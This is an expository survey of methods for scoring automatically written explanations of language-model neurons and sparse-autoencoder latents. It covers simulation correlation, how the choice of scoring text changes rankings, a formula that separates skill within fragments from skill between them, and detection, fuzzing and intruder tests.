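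A correct explanation can also score badly because the simulator applies it badly. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger models made better simulators, but none reached human performance when people evaluated the simulations. Changing the simulator while keeping the explanation fixed would show how much of a low score is due to the simulator.

Finally, a neuron may have no good short explanation. OpenAI notes in its summary of the work that a neuron may represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that explanations written in a single pass are poor at capturing neurons with several meanings. Their method first separates the activations into distinct concepts.

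However, a neuron with several meanings can still score fairly well. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, is on for a small share of tokens, and has k unrelated meanings that are equally common. An explanation that captures one meaning perfectly and misses the rest scores about 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.50 for four. A score of 0.147 would require about 46 meanings. This is only a rough guide because real activations vary in strength, but it suggests that a handful of clear meanings can't by themselves explain a very low score. Either the explainer missed every meaning, the simulator couldn't use the explanation, or much of the neuron's activity doesn't fit any clear meaning.

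OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions also raised explanation scores. This is consistent with the idea that the activation function affects which features line up with the neuron axes, though sparser neurons may also be easier to simulate.

### Scores across GPT-2 XL

Most neurons' explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. It also found many neurons that looked interesting to the researchers but that GPT-4 did not explain well.

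Scores were lower in later layers. They also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues explained neurons in larger models, which OpenAI suggests may be because later layers are harder to explain. The simulator is probably not the only cause, because scores were also lower in later layers when researchers applied a method that needs no simulator to learned directions in the language model BERT. That method, described by Atkinson and Feucht, asks a language model to write new text that fits an explanation and measures how much the text raises the activation. The explainer could still be the cause, since both methods rely on a language model to write the explanation.

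Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a lookup table, which stores the neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token appears. In a second baseline, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the tokens with the highest averages. These baselines show whether a neuron responds to more than individual words. If a neuron is active on "bank" only when the text is about rivers, the table will predict the same activation for every "bank", and an explanation that mentions rivers should do better. These comparisons helped the researchers find neurons with less obvious behaviour, such as some that respond to similes.

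The lookup table would also be useful for random directions because it needs no description in words, so it can separate directions that are hard to predict from those that are only hard to describe. If the table predicted random directions about as well as neurons, but written explanations did much worse on random directions, the neurons' advantage would be that they can be described briefly.

The published scores also contain a small error. In an August 2023 notice, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI says it had run the models with a slightly different version of GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the resulting activations were off by a median of 0.009, and by 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile. This should hardly matter for strong activations, but it could matter more for a neuron whose activation is close to zero on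 most of the text used to score it.

### Checks against people

GPT-4 both writes the explanations and uses them to simulate activations, so an explanation could help the simulator without meaning anything to a person. To check for this, Bills and colleagues asked people to judge explanations, and found that people preferred the ones with higher scores. People also wrote their own explanations, which OpenAI reports were better than GPT-4's.

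This is good evidence that the score can help choose the better of two explanations for a neuron. Researchers would need human judgements of both neurons and random directions before using the score to compare them, as with the image-similarity scores.

An explanation that is too broad can also score highly. Suppose a neuron responds only to tennis and the explanation is "words about sport". If the scoring text contains tennis but no other sport, the extra breadth doesn't lower the score. But if other sports are common and the simulator marks ten times as many tokens as it should, the score for an on-off neuron drops to about 0.32. In their paper's list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit one of the researchers with noticing that explanations were often too broad.

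*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter standard to the same explanations, requiring the neuron to be active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even the highest-confidence explanations were far from faithful. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-performing explanations were extremely vague, which makes it hard to say what would count as a failure.

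Interpreting a score also requires knowing what a wrong explanation would score. Oikarinen et al. found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common measures give the same score even after massive changes to the labels marking where a concept occurs. For simulation scores, one could give each neuron another neuron's explanation and rerun the simulation. A simulator might score above zero with any explanation, just by predicting higher activations for unusual words than for "the" and "of". Subtracting the score from the swapped explanation would show how much the original explanation contributed, much as replacing the reference images did in the human experiments.

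### Directions optimised from random starts

Bills and colleagues wanted to know whether other directions in a layer are easier to explain than its neurons. They started from random directions and alternated between two steps. First, they generated an explanation of the current direction and used it to simulate activations, as they would for a neuron. Then they kept the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them.

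In layer 10, their final directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, while neurons in that layer averaged 0.147. Atkinson and Feucht say 0.718 is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. If that percentage covers the whole model, about 4,600 neurons still scored higher.

The second step is possible because the correlation changes smoothly with the direction. With the simulated activations fixed, the score of a direction u is

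r(u) = u·c / (σ √(uᵀΣu))

where c lists each neuron's covariance with the simulated activations, Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons on the scoring text, and σ is the standard deviation of the simulated activations. The score is highest when u is proportional to Σ⁻¹c. That is the direction one would get from a linear regression that predicts the simulated activations from the neurons. So the second step gradually turns the direction into a detector for whatever the explainer has just described.

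Suppose three of a random direction's top fragments happen to mention food, and the explainer writes "words about food". The adjustment then gives more weight to neurons that are active on food words. In the next round, more of the top fragments are about food, so the explanation is easier to write and the activations are easier to simulate. The process could end with a good food detector even if the original direction had almost nothing to do with food.

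Combining neurons can greatly raise the score. If k neurons are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of r with the simulated activations, the best combination has a correlation of r√k. With r = 0.147, it takes 24 neurons to reach 0.72. A direction can therefore match an explanation well even if no single neuron does, though this doesn't mean that the optimised directions used 24 neurons.

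### What the gap between 0.147 and 0.718 shows

The gap is between neurons and learned directions. The search started from random directions, but an algorithm then fitted them to activations. Comparing neurons with random directions requires the starting directions' average score before the first adjustment. Atkinson and Feucht report neither this average nor the distribution the starting directions were drawn from.

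Neurons could easily score higher than typical random directions even if many other directions score higher than neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so a random direction in that space is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Even if the layer contained 10,000 unrelated directions that were easy to explain, the one nearest to a random direction would typically be about 87 degrees away. The search can turn a direction that far, so its success does not show whether the directions it started from scored higher or lower on average than the neurons' 0.147.

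A more basic objection to the optimised score is that Bills and colleagues chose these directions because they scored well, whereas the neurons' average includes every kind of neuron. This weakens the claim that the layer as a whole is easier to understand along new axes, though not the claim that more explainable directions exist. A search that runs one direction at a time might find the same few easy concepts repeatedly, and a few hundred good directions might cover little of what the layer represents. One could test this by searching for 6,400 directions that differ from one another and checking how much of the layer's variation they capture.

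Fitting directions to the score could also inflate it. Twenty fragments of 64 tokens contain only 1,280 tokens, fewer than the 6,400 adjustable weights, so some direction will usually match any set of simulated activations perfectly. Even with 64,000 tokens, a full regression on meaningless predictions would give a correlation of about 0.32 on the same text. The procedure adjusts the direction gradually instead of solving the regression, and writing a new explanation in each round should expose some of the accidental matches. Still, the final score is trustworthy only if it comes from text that was not used to adjust the direction. Atkinson and Feucht do not say whether Bills and colleagues held any text back for this. Overfitting seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, but it could account for a substantial part of it.

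The search also rewards any concept that a linear combination of neurons can detect, whether or not later layers use it. Layer 10 is early in the model and probably still carries a lot of information about the current word, so the search might find a direction for "words that start with a capital letter".

### Scoring random directions fairly

Running the procedure on random directions would give the missing average, but the procedure suits neurons better. In the simulator's instructions, each neuron looks for some particular thing and most activations are 0. Activations along random directions are not mostly 0, and about half are negative, which the explainer cannot see after the rescaling.

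This alone could produce a low score. Suppose a random direction's activations follow a normal distribution on ordinary text, and a simulator exactly predicts every activation more than two standard deviations above average but predicts 0 everywhere else. Its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.37 with the real activations. The same skill at predicting strong activations would earn a score close to 1 for a neuron that is active on 2% of tokens.

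A fair comparison would therefore include both plain random directions and the threshold control described earlier, with the same number of fragments for every direction and no optimisation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods cost about $200,000, or roughly 13 cents each. At that price, 500 random directions would cost under $70. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, small enough to show whether the average was above or below 0.147. A LessWrong post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, later used the same procedure to compare several kinds of direction, with 40 to 150 of each.

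## How the choice of scoring text changes the ranking

The text used to compute a simulation score can change which kind of direction scores highest. In an early test on a small language model, neurons scored well above random directions and about the same as learned ones. When the researchers split the same text into two parts and scored each separately, the learned directions scored highest on both.

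### Four kinds of scoring text

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a small version of OpenAI's procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They took one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded a direction's activations on them. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of the 20 fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to simulate the activations on ten more fragments, five strongly activating and five chosen at random.

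Top-only scoring computes the correlation on the 320 tokens of the five strong fragments, and random-only scoring uses the 320 tokens of the five random ones. Top-and-random scoring computes a single correlation over all 640 tokens. It also compares tokens in strong fragments with tokens in random ones, so it is not the average of the other two scores.

Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to score on random text alone if they had enough of it, but small random samples seldom contain strong activations. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 has about a 73% chance of being inactive on all 320 tokens in a sample, which leaves no correlation to compute. They therefore drew the random fragments only from fragments where the direction's activation varies.

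"Random" text differs between kinds of direction. A random direction's activation varies in practically every fragment, so its random fragments are ordinary text. If a latent is active in only 1% of fragments, its random fragments all come from that 1% and may resemble its strong fragments much more closely than ordinary text does.

Bricken and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, scored explanations across the whole activation range, including weak and moderate activations. For each unit they used 60 examples of nine tokens, or 540 predictions, and drew half of the examples from the 11 activation intervals described earlier. This sampling makes active tokens more common than in ordinary text, so they weighted the tokens to correct for it. If active tokens are 50 times as common, for example, each should count for a fiftieth as much.

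The study also used Spearman's correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank so that a few very large activations can't dominate the score. A unit scored zero if the simulator, Anthropic's Claude, predicted the same value for every token. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, in line with Jermyn's ratings, but the comparison did not include random directions.

### Which errors each score punishes

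EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it includes "stop" in other contexts, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". For a latent that is either on or off and rarely on, the correlation between simulated and actual activations is roughly √(precision × recall). Precision is the share of tokens marked by the simulator that are active, and recall is the share of active tokens that it marks.

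Suppose the strong fragments contain ten active tokens, five after each of the two words, and "stop" doesn't appear in the random fragments. With top-and-random scoring, the broad explanation scores 1 and the narrow one scores √0.5 = 0.71. Now suppose that in a large sample of ordinary text, nine out of ten uses of "stop" follow neither word. The broad explanation then scores √0.1 = 0.32, as in the earlier tennis example, while the narrow one still scores 0.71, so the ranking reverses.

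Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, make a similar comparison of the scores, drawing partly on Bills and colleagues. Top-and-random scoring penalizes predictions that are too low more than ones that are too high, so overly broad explanations tend to score well. Random-only scoring tests how well an explanation captures a unit's behaviour on text like the model's training data, but a small sample may contain no tokens with high real activations, or none with high predicted ones.

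Top-and-random scoring can also give a polysemantic neuron a high score for an incomplete explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues introduced it partly because neurons are rarely active on random text, and partly to see how well the method would work if polysemanticity were already solved. If a neuron responds to cats and tax forms but the fragments that activate it most are all about cats, the explanation "cats" can score well. It loses points only if some of the random fragments are about tax forms.

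| Scoring text | Main test | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top-only | Which tokens are active in strong fragments | False predictions in other text |
| Random-only | Behaviour on ordinary text | Rare but strong activations, if the sample is small |
| Top-and-random | Strong fragments against random ones, and tokens within both | Overly broad explanations |
| Activation range | Weak, moderate and strong activations | Rare false predictions, if there are few random examples |

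### Neurons and latents change places

Bai and Ma's main aim was to test a transformer with sparsity built into its layers, but they also trained sparse autoencoders on small networks built like GPT-2. In the one-layer network, neurons scored higher than latents on both of OpenAI's scores:

| | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random-only | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| Top-and-random | 0.088 | 0.054 |

On Bai and Ma's version of the activation-range score, latents scored higher than neurons in the same network. In another of their comparisons, replacing neurons with latents raised this score by 0.38 but the top-and-random score by only 0.065. In the three-layer network, latents also scored slightly higher than neurons in every layer with top-and-random scoring, so changing the scoring text does not always reverse the ranking.

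Bai and Ma's explanation is that the latents were inactive on nearly 99% of tokens. In a 64-token fragment, the simulator has to find one or two active tokens. Their activation-range score uses eight-token excerpts, which makes active tokens easier to find. Only five of its 47 excerpts are random, while 22 come from across the activation range and 20 are strong excerpts, ten of them cut to three tokens. They don't mention the weighting that Bricken and colleagues used to correct for having so little random text. Latents may therefore have scored well partly because most of the text came from places where they were active.

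The OpenAI-style scores also depend on the simulator, and Bai and Ma mostly used one with 7 billion parameters. The top-and-random score of the one-layer network's neurons rose from 0.090 to 0.134 when they used a version of the same model ten times larger. That increase is larger than the 0.034 gap between neurons and latents in the table, so the table is weak evidence about which units are easier to explain. The table does show that a small advantage on one score doesn't always carry over to another.

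### Scores in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Preliminary results from their project appeared online in the summer of 2023. They came from the comparison mentioned earlier, which used 40 to 150 directions per method.

The preliminary experiments compared neurons in an early 2,048-neuron MLP layer with 2,048 latents, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions whose activations are statistically independent. Latents scored higher than neurons and random directions. Principal components and ICA directions did no better than neurons.

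The result for principal components probably overstates how interpretable they are. The researchers scored the first components in order of variance, and found that about the first 30 were highly interpretable and the rest were no better than neurons. Those 30 make up only 1.5% of all the components, but at least a fifth of any sample of the first 150 or fewer.

A latent that is fairly easy to interpret can also get a modest score. One latent's activation was 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign and 4.9 on a dollar sign. GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the dollar sign, and the latent scored 0.38 with top-and-random scoring. An explanation that covered all currency symbols would probably have scored higher.

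### Giving random directions a threshold

The latents' higher scores could have come from their learned bias, which is almost always negative and so removes weak activations. For example, a bias of −2 turns an activation of 1.5 into zero and one of 5 into 3. A random direction keeps all its weak activations, which are probably mostly noise and hard to predict from any explanation.

The researchers therefore gave random directions a negative bias of proportional size, followed by ReLU, but this did not noticeably improve the directions' top-and-random scores. When they removed the bias from the latents, the latents still scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions with top-and-random scoring. So the latents' directions matter, and their thresholds do not account for the whole advantage.

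With random-only scoring, however, explanations of latents without their biases were almost useless for predicting activations, while adding a bias to neurons and random directions may have helped slightly. The researchers suggest that a bias has two opposing effects. It removes noise, which makes it easier to predict which tokens in a fragment are active. But it also restricts the random fragments to those in which some activation remains, which makes them harder to distinguish from the strong fragments and lowers the top-and-random score.

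The lack of improvement for random directions is therefore ambiguous. The bias may have helped within fragments and hurt between them. A bias of proportional size also does not necessarily make a random direction active on the same share of tokens as a latent. Still, if noise had been hiding clear patterns among the strong activations of random directions, removing it would probably have raised their scores at least somewhat.

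Cunningham and colleagues later ran a related test in the residual stream, with principal components and ICA directions. On each token they kept the K most active directions and set the rest to zero, with K equal to the average number of latents active in a comparable autoencoder. Making the directions sparse removed at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that latents were still more interpretable than neurons after the neurons had been made sparse in this way.

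### The odd result in the residual stream

In the residual stream after an early layer, the latents' average top-and-random score was no higher than that of the neurons (here, the stream's 512 coordinates). These neurons scored well above random directions and also above the neurons in the MLP layer.

The argument about privileged bases predicts the opposite, since only the MLP's hidden layer has a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately.

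When the researchers scored the strong and random fragments separately, latents outperformed every other kind of direction on both sets, but they did not lead when the two sets were scored together. This is because scoring either set alone mostly tests whether an explanation predicts differences among similar fragments. Scoring them together also tests whether the explanation distinguishes strong fragments from random ones, and residual-stream neurons did well at this.

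Some of these neurons had high activations throughout a fragment. A few were highly active in text that was mostly numbers, and GPT-4 explained them with phrases such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists". A simulator with this explanation can predict high activations throughout a page of numbers and low ones throughout a news story. It gets a good pooled score even if it can't predict which tokens on that page have the highest activations.

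Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that some residual-stream coordinates reach extreme values. This may be related, because a coordinate whose activations stay unusually high in one kind of text would be easy to explain at this level. The preliminary experiments did not test this connection.

### Cunningham and colleagues' larger comparison

In the full paper, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions of each kind in the residual stream of every layer, with 95% confidence intervals. They set the negative activations of neurons and random directions to zero to make the comparison fairer. With top-and-random scoring, latents scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, about the same as ICA directions in layer 4, and barely higher in the final layer. With random-only scoring, all scores were considerably lower, but latents still did best, especially in early layers.

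The scores of individual latents varied widely. These are the first five in an early layer, in an arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's explanation | Top-and-random score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

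The scores average 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If that spread is typical, the average over 150 latents has a 95% margin of error of about 0.045, and the difference between two kinds of direction has a margin of about 0.06. With a sample of 40, the smallest in the preliminary experiments, the margin on the difference would be about 0.12. The small gaps in the preliminary results could easily be noise, but the large gap between residual-stream neurons and random directions probably isn't.

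Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has coordinates also scored well, so the latents' advantage did not depend on having more directions to choose from. But the procedure skips any direction whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. This matters most in MLP layers, where Cunningham and colleagues found that, in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score. The average score for these layers therefore covers only the latents that pass the filter.

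They also found that directions whose activations have a long tail of high values tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of about 0.2 between skew and score. Activations along random directions are usually close to normally distributed, so a long tail suggests that a direction responds to something distinct. ICA searches for directions whose activations are far from normally distributed, which may be why its scores came closest to those of the latents.

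Unlike the preliminary results, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that they did not find residual-stream neurons any more interpretable than random directions. They say this when discussing random-only scores, so it may not conflict with the earlier top-and-random result. If the neurons' advantage came from telling strong fragments from random ones, it should disappear when the strong fragments are left out. Setting negative activations to zero, or scoring more directions, could also have changed the result. Whatever the explanation, these experiments give no good reason to think that residual-stream neurons are better than random directions at distinguishing individual tokens.

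### Splitting the correlation in two

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint dated October 2026, gives a formula that separates skill within fragments from skill between them. Let a_st be the true activation on token t of fragment s, m_s the average activation in that fragment and m the average over all tokens. Let â_st, m̂_s and m̂ be the same quantities for the simulated activations. Each true activation differs from the overall average by

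a_st − m = (a_st − m_s) + (m_s − m)

The first part is the token's difference from its fragment's average, and the second is the fragment's difference from the overall average. The simulated activations split in the same way. The numerator of the correlation is the sum of the products of the true and simulated differences. The products of a within-fragment part and a between-fragment part add up to zero, because the within-fragment parts sum to zero in each fragment while the between-fragment part stays constant. That leaves

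Σ(a_st − m)(â_st − m̂) = Σ(a_st − m_s)(â_st − m̂_s) + Σ(m_s − m)(m̂_s − m̂)

The variance splits in the same way. Let η² be the share of the true activations' variance that lies between fragments, and η̂² the same share for the simulated activations. Let r_w be the correlation between the true and simulated within-fragment differences over all tokens. Let r_b be the correlation between the true and simulated fragment averages, with each fragment weighted by its number of tokens. Dividing the sum above by the square root of the product of the two total sums of squares gives

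r = r_w√(1 − η²)√(1 − η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂

In an invented example with two directions, half of direction A's variance lies between fragments, and the simulator gives every token its fragment's true average. The averages are correct, so r_b = 1. All the simulated variance is between fragments, so η̂ = 1 and the within-fragment term is zero. The score is √0.5 = 0.71. For direction B, η = η̂ = 0.2 and r_w = r_b = 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.50.

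| | Within-fragment term | Between-fragment term | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Direction B | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Direction A has the higher score even though its explanation doesn't identify which tokens in a fragment are active. This case is not especially unusual. If there are equal numbers of strong and random fragments, the average activation is two units higher in every strong fragment than in every random one, and the standard deviation within each fragment is one unit, then half the variance lies between fragments.

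In that case, the simulator would also predict a single value for all tokens in the strong fragments and a single value for all tokens in the random ones. These predictions would have no skill within either half, whereas the predictions for B could score about 0.5 on both. Pythia-70M's residual stream shows a less extreme version of this pattern.

A simulator that gives every token in a fragment the same value cannot score above η. This limit is low for a very sparse latent. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on one token in each of the five strong fragments and zero on the other 635 tokens. Only about 0.8% of its variance lies between fragments, so η is 0.09. A simulator could score up to 0.71 on direction A just by recognising the right kind of passage, but only up to 0.09 on this latent. Top-and-random scoring therefore gives directions with broad, sustained activations a way to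 score well that is mostly unavailable to sparse latents.

Telling passages apart can be the right skill to reward. Bricken and colleagues found many latents that respond to a context, such as one active throughout long DNA sequences. "DNA sequences" is a good explanation of that latent even if it can't predict small differences between one nucleotide and the next, so a within-fragment score would undervalue the explanation. But if researchers want to know how a model processes individual tokens, they learn little from a high score that comes only from recognising passages. Reporting both terms would show which skill produced the score.

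### Beating GPT-4 without an explanation

Chen applied the formula to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data. With top-and-random scoring, GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A hypothetical predictor that knew each fragment's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, scored 0.288. This predictor is an upper limit and not a usable method, because it requires the true activations.

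A simpler rule reached much of that limit without using the activations or the explanation. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest fragments first, so Chen predicted 1 for every token in those fragments and 0 for every other token. This rule scored 0.227 overall and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

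GPT-4 did not see the order of the fragments, so it could not have used the same trick. It could have recognised strong fragments from their content, but other figures in the preprint suggest this was not the main source of its score. On average, r_w was 0.143, r_b 0.270 and η̂ 0.296. Putting these averages into the formula gives contributions of about 0.13 from within fragments and 0.02 from between them. The calculation is rough, because an average of products differs from a product of averages, but the total of 0.15 is close to the actual 0.160. So the low scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons seem to reflect mainly how well GPT-4 predicted individual tokens.

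The problem in Pythia-70M's residual stream may affect MLP neurons less. The average η of 0.288 means that differences between fragments account for only about 8% of the variance, far less than for direction A. Chen did not analyse random directions or the directions that Bills and colleagues optimised, so it is unclear how much of the optimised directions' average of 0.718 came from recognising passages.

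The choice of scoring text can also change the ranking of simulators. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, on the same neurons with GPT-4's explanations. Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 scored 0.160, but 0.027 of this 0.037 lead came from differences between fragments. With rank correlation, Jev had no lead, scoring 0.074 to GPT-4's 0.083.

When Chen gave each neuron an explanation written for a different one, Jev's score fell to 0.017. The earlier worry that a simulator might score well with any explanation therefore seems minor, at least for Jev on this data. This baseline is a better test of whether a simulator uses the explanation than the fragment-order rule is, because a simulator could use the explanation well and still score below that rule.

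### Where the fragments are cut

A scorer can also use the position of the strongest token to predict activations. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data on latents, stores short examples of each latent's activity. For one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, these are 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation. In a random sample of 500 latents, 91% of the active examples peaked on the middle token. Chen scored an average of 0.732 by predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest.

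This could distort a comparison between latents and random directions. The rule gets a perfect score of 1 on a latent that is active only on the middle token, and equally strongly in every window. It scores only about 0.6 on a random direction whose activation is always 3 on the middle token but varies around zero on the other tokens, with a standard deviation of 1. The latent would appear much easier to predict even if neither direction had an explanation.

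For 49 of the latents, Chen removed this clue by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. The middle-token rule then scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the wrong ones, and 0.285 of its score came from within the windows. Jev had scored 0.478 for the same latents on Neuronpedia's windows, though those windows also differed in length and in the share of inactive text.

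Jev ranked the latents fairly similarly on both sets of windows (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen's planned test did not show that the position clue changed their order. But all 49 latents came from one autoencoder, so the clue would probably have helped most of them in much the same way. Neurons and random directions are less sparse, and the test can't rule out that the clue changes how they rank relative to latents.

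## Detection, fuzzing and the stability of automated scores

Simulation is slow and expensive because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. In newer tests, such as detection and fuzzing, a language model makes simpler judgements. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

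### Four tests and an example of each

In detection, a language model (the scorer) reads an explanation and a few short passages, then decides which passages activate the unit. If the explanation is "words connected with dogs", the scorer should accept "she left the kennel open" and reject "she left the window open". Detection tests only whether the scorer can recognise the right kind of passage, while simulation also tests whether it can find the token responsible.

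In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. In one example from the scorer's instructions, the explanation is about the tight end, a position in American football. Marks on "tight end" are correct, while marks on "about" and "men" in a passage on coaches are wrong. The scorer only has to judge tokens that are already marked, whereas in simulation it must find the active tokens itself and estimate how strong their activations are.

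The sample answers in these instructions are not entirely consistent. In the detection version, a passage about a defensive end doesn't count as a match for the tight end explanation, but one about tackles and guards does. The sample answers may therefore leave it unclear how strictly a scorer should read an explanation.

Purity is a metric from the FADE evaluation framework. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly), and the test drops passages rated 1. It then ranks the remaining passages by the unit's real activation and computes the average precision. Suppose the ratings for "dogs", from the strongest activation to the weakest, are 2, 2, 0, 2, 0. At each dog passage, the share of dog passages so far is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the purity is the average of these shares, 0.92. If the third passage, which has no dogs, had ranked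 first, the purity would be 0.64.

Purity measures whether strong activations occur only when the concept is present, and it doesn't require anyone to predict an activation. A neuron that responds to dogs and tax forms gets a low score for the explanation "dogs" if passages about tax forms rank near the top. A random ranking scores roughly the share of passages that contain the concept, so a purity of 0.6 is about chance level if 60% of the passages contain it.

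In the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*) show a judge four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. For example, four passages might mention a kennel, a puppy, a leash and a dog show, while the fifth mentions a train timetable. A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time. The test doesn't use an explanation of the latent, so it avoids a problem with simulation, which can fail because nobody found the right words for a pattern. The judge only has to notice that the passages have something in common.

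However, a polysemantic unit can do well on the intruder test. Suppose a neuron has two unrelated meanings that are equally common, and the judge recognises both. Half the time, its four passages split four to none or two to two, so the intruder is the only passage that matches no other, and the judge finds it. The other half of the time, they split three to one, so two passages match no other and the judge must guess between them. The expected accuracy is therefore 75%. With four equally common meanings it would be about 46%, still well above chance.

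### Neurons, latents and random latents on the same tests

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* used detection and fuzzing to compare neurons with latents in two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations from 32-token passages and also scored those explanations. The standard test used 100 activating passages per unit, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating passages. The researchers made the neurons sparse by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active on each token.

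They also scored a random control, with 131,072 isotropic random directions, of which only the 50 most active on each token counted. These random latents are close to the threshold control described earlier. They also avoid the problem of inputs with unusually large activation vectors, because each token activates exactly 50 directions however long its vector is. These are the median scores:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
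|---|---|---|
| Latents with randomly chosen explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random latents | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma neurons, 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma neurons, 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma latents, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma latents, dictionary of 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama neurons, 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama neurons, 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
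| Llama latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Learned latents clearly score highest in both models. If a scorer either works out the answer or guesses, the fuzzing scores for Gemma imply that it worked out 52% of the answers for the best latents, 24% for the sparser neurons and 10% for random latents.

The 0.07 gap in median fuzzing score between Gemma's neurons and the random latents is unlikely to be sampling error. The published quartiles imply standard deviations of about 0.12 for the neurons' scores and 0.07 for the random latents' scores. Even with only 100 units of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the medians would be about 0.034, roughly half the gap.

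Sparsity probably doesn't explain the gap either. Each layer of Gemma 2 9B has far fewer than 131,072 neurons, so each neuron is among the top 32 much more often than a random latent is among the top 50. Keeping fewer neurons per token raised the neurons' scores, so the greater sparsity of random latents should, if anything, have raised theirs.

A difference in location could matter more. The random latents seem to be directions in the residual stream, so if the neurons came from an MLP, the two would differ in layer as well as direction. The Llama neurons scored about the same as the random latents, but those latents appear to come from Gemma, so the result is little evidence of whether Llama's neurons score higher than random directions in Llama.

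Because half the passages in these tests activate the unit, a high score can also overstate how well the scorer would pick out active passages in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer correctly classifies 90% of activating passages and 90% of non-activating ones, and the unit is active in one passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would accept 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the accepted passages would be active. For a neuron that is active in one passage in ten, half of the passages accepted with the same accuracy would be active.

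If text is chosen only at random, a sample may again contain no active examples. Zhang and Wang (2026) raise this objection in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* to tests that measure only whether a unit is active. Deliberately including activating passages avoids this problem, but random non-activating passages seldom contain near misses, so an explanation that is too broad can still score well, as it can with top-and-random scoring.

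### How far the tests agree

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* computed several scores for the same 800 explanations of Gemma latents. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. This makes sense, because fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens are active, while detection depends on the passage as a whole.

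Some latents have explanations that score well on one test and badly on another. The explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted the explanation, but almost any passage contains such a verb, so the explanation didn't help it pick out the passages that activated the latent. Another latent responded to web addresses containing query parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to work out which parts of each address were active.

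The researchers also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted passages of text. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing may have correlated best because the raters could see the active tokens, which made their task very similar to fuzzing.

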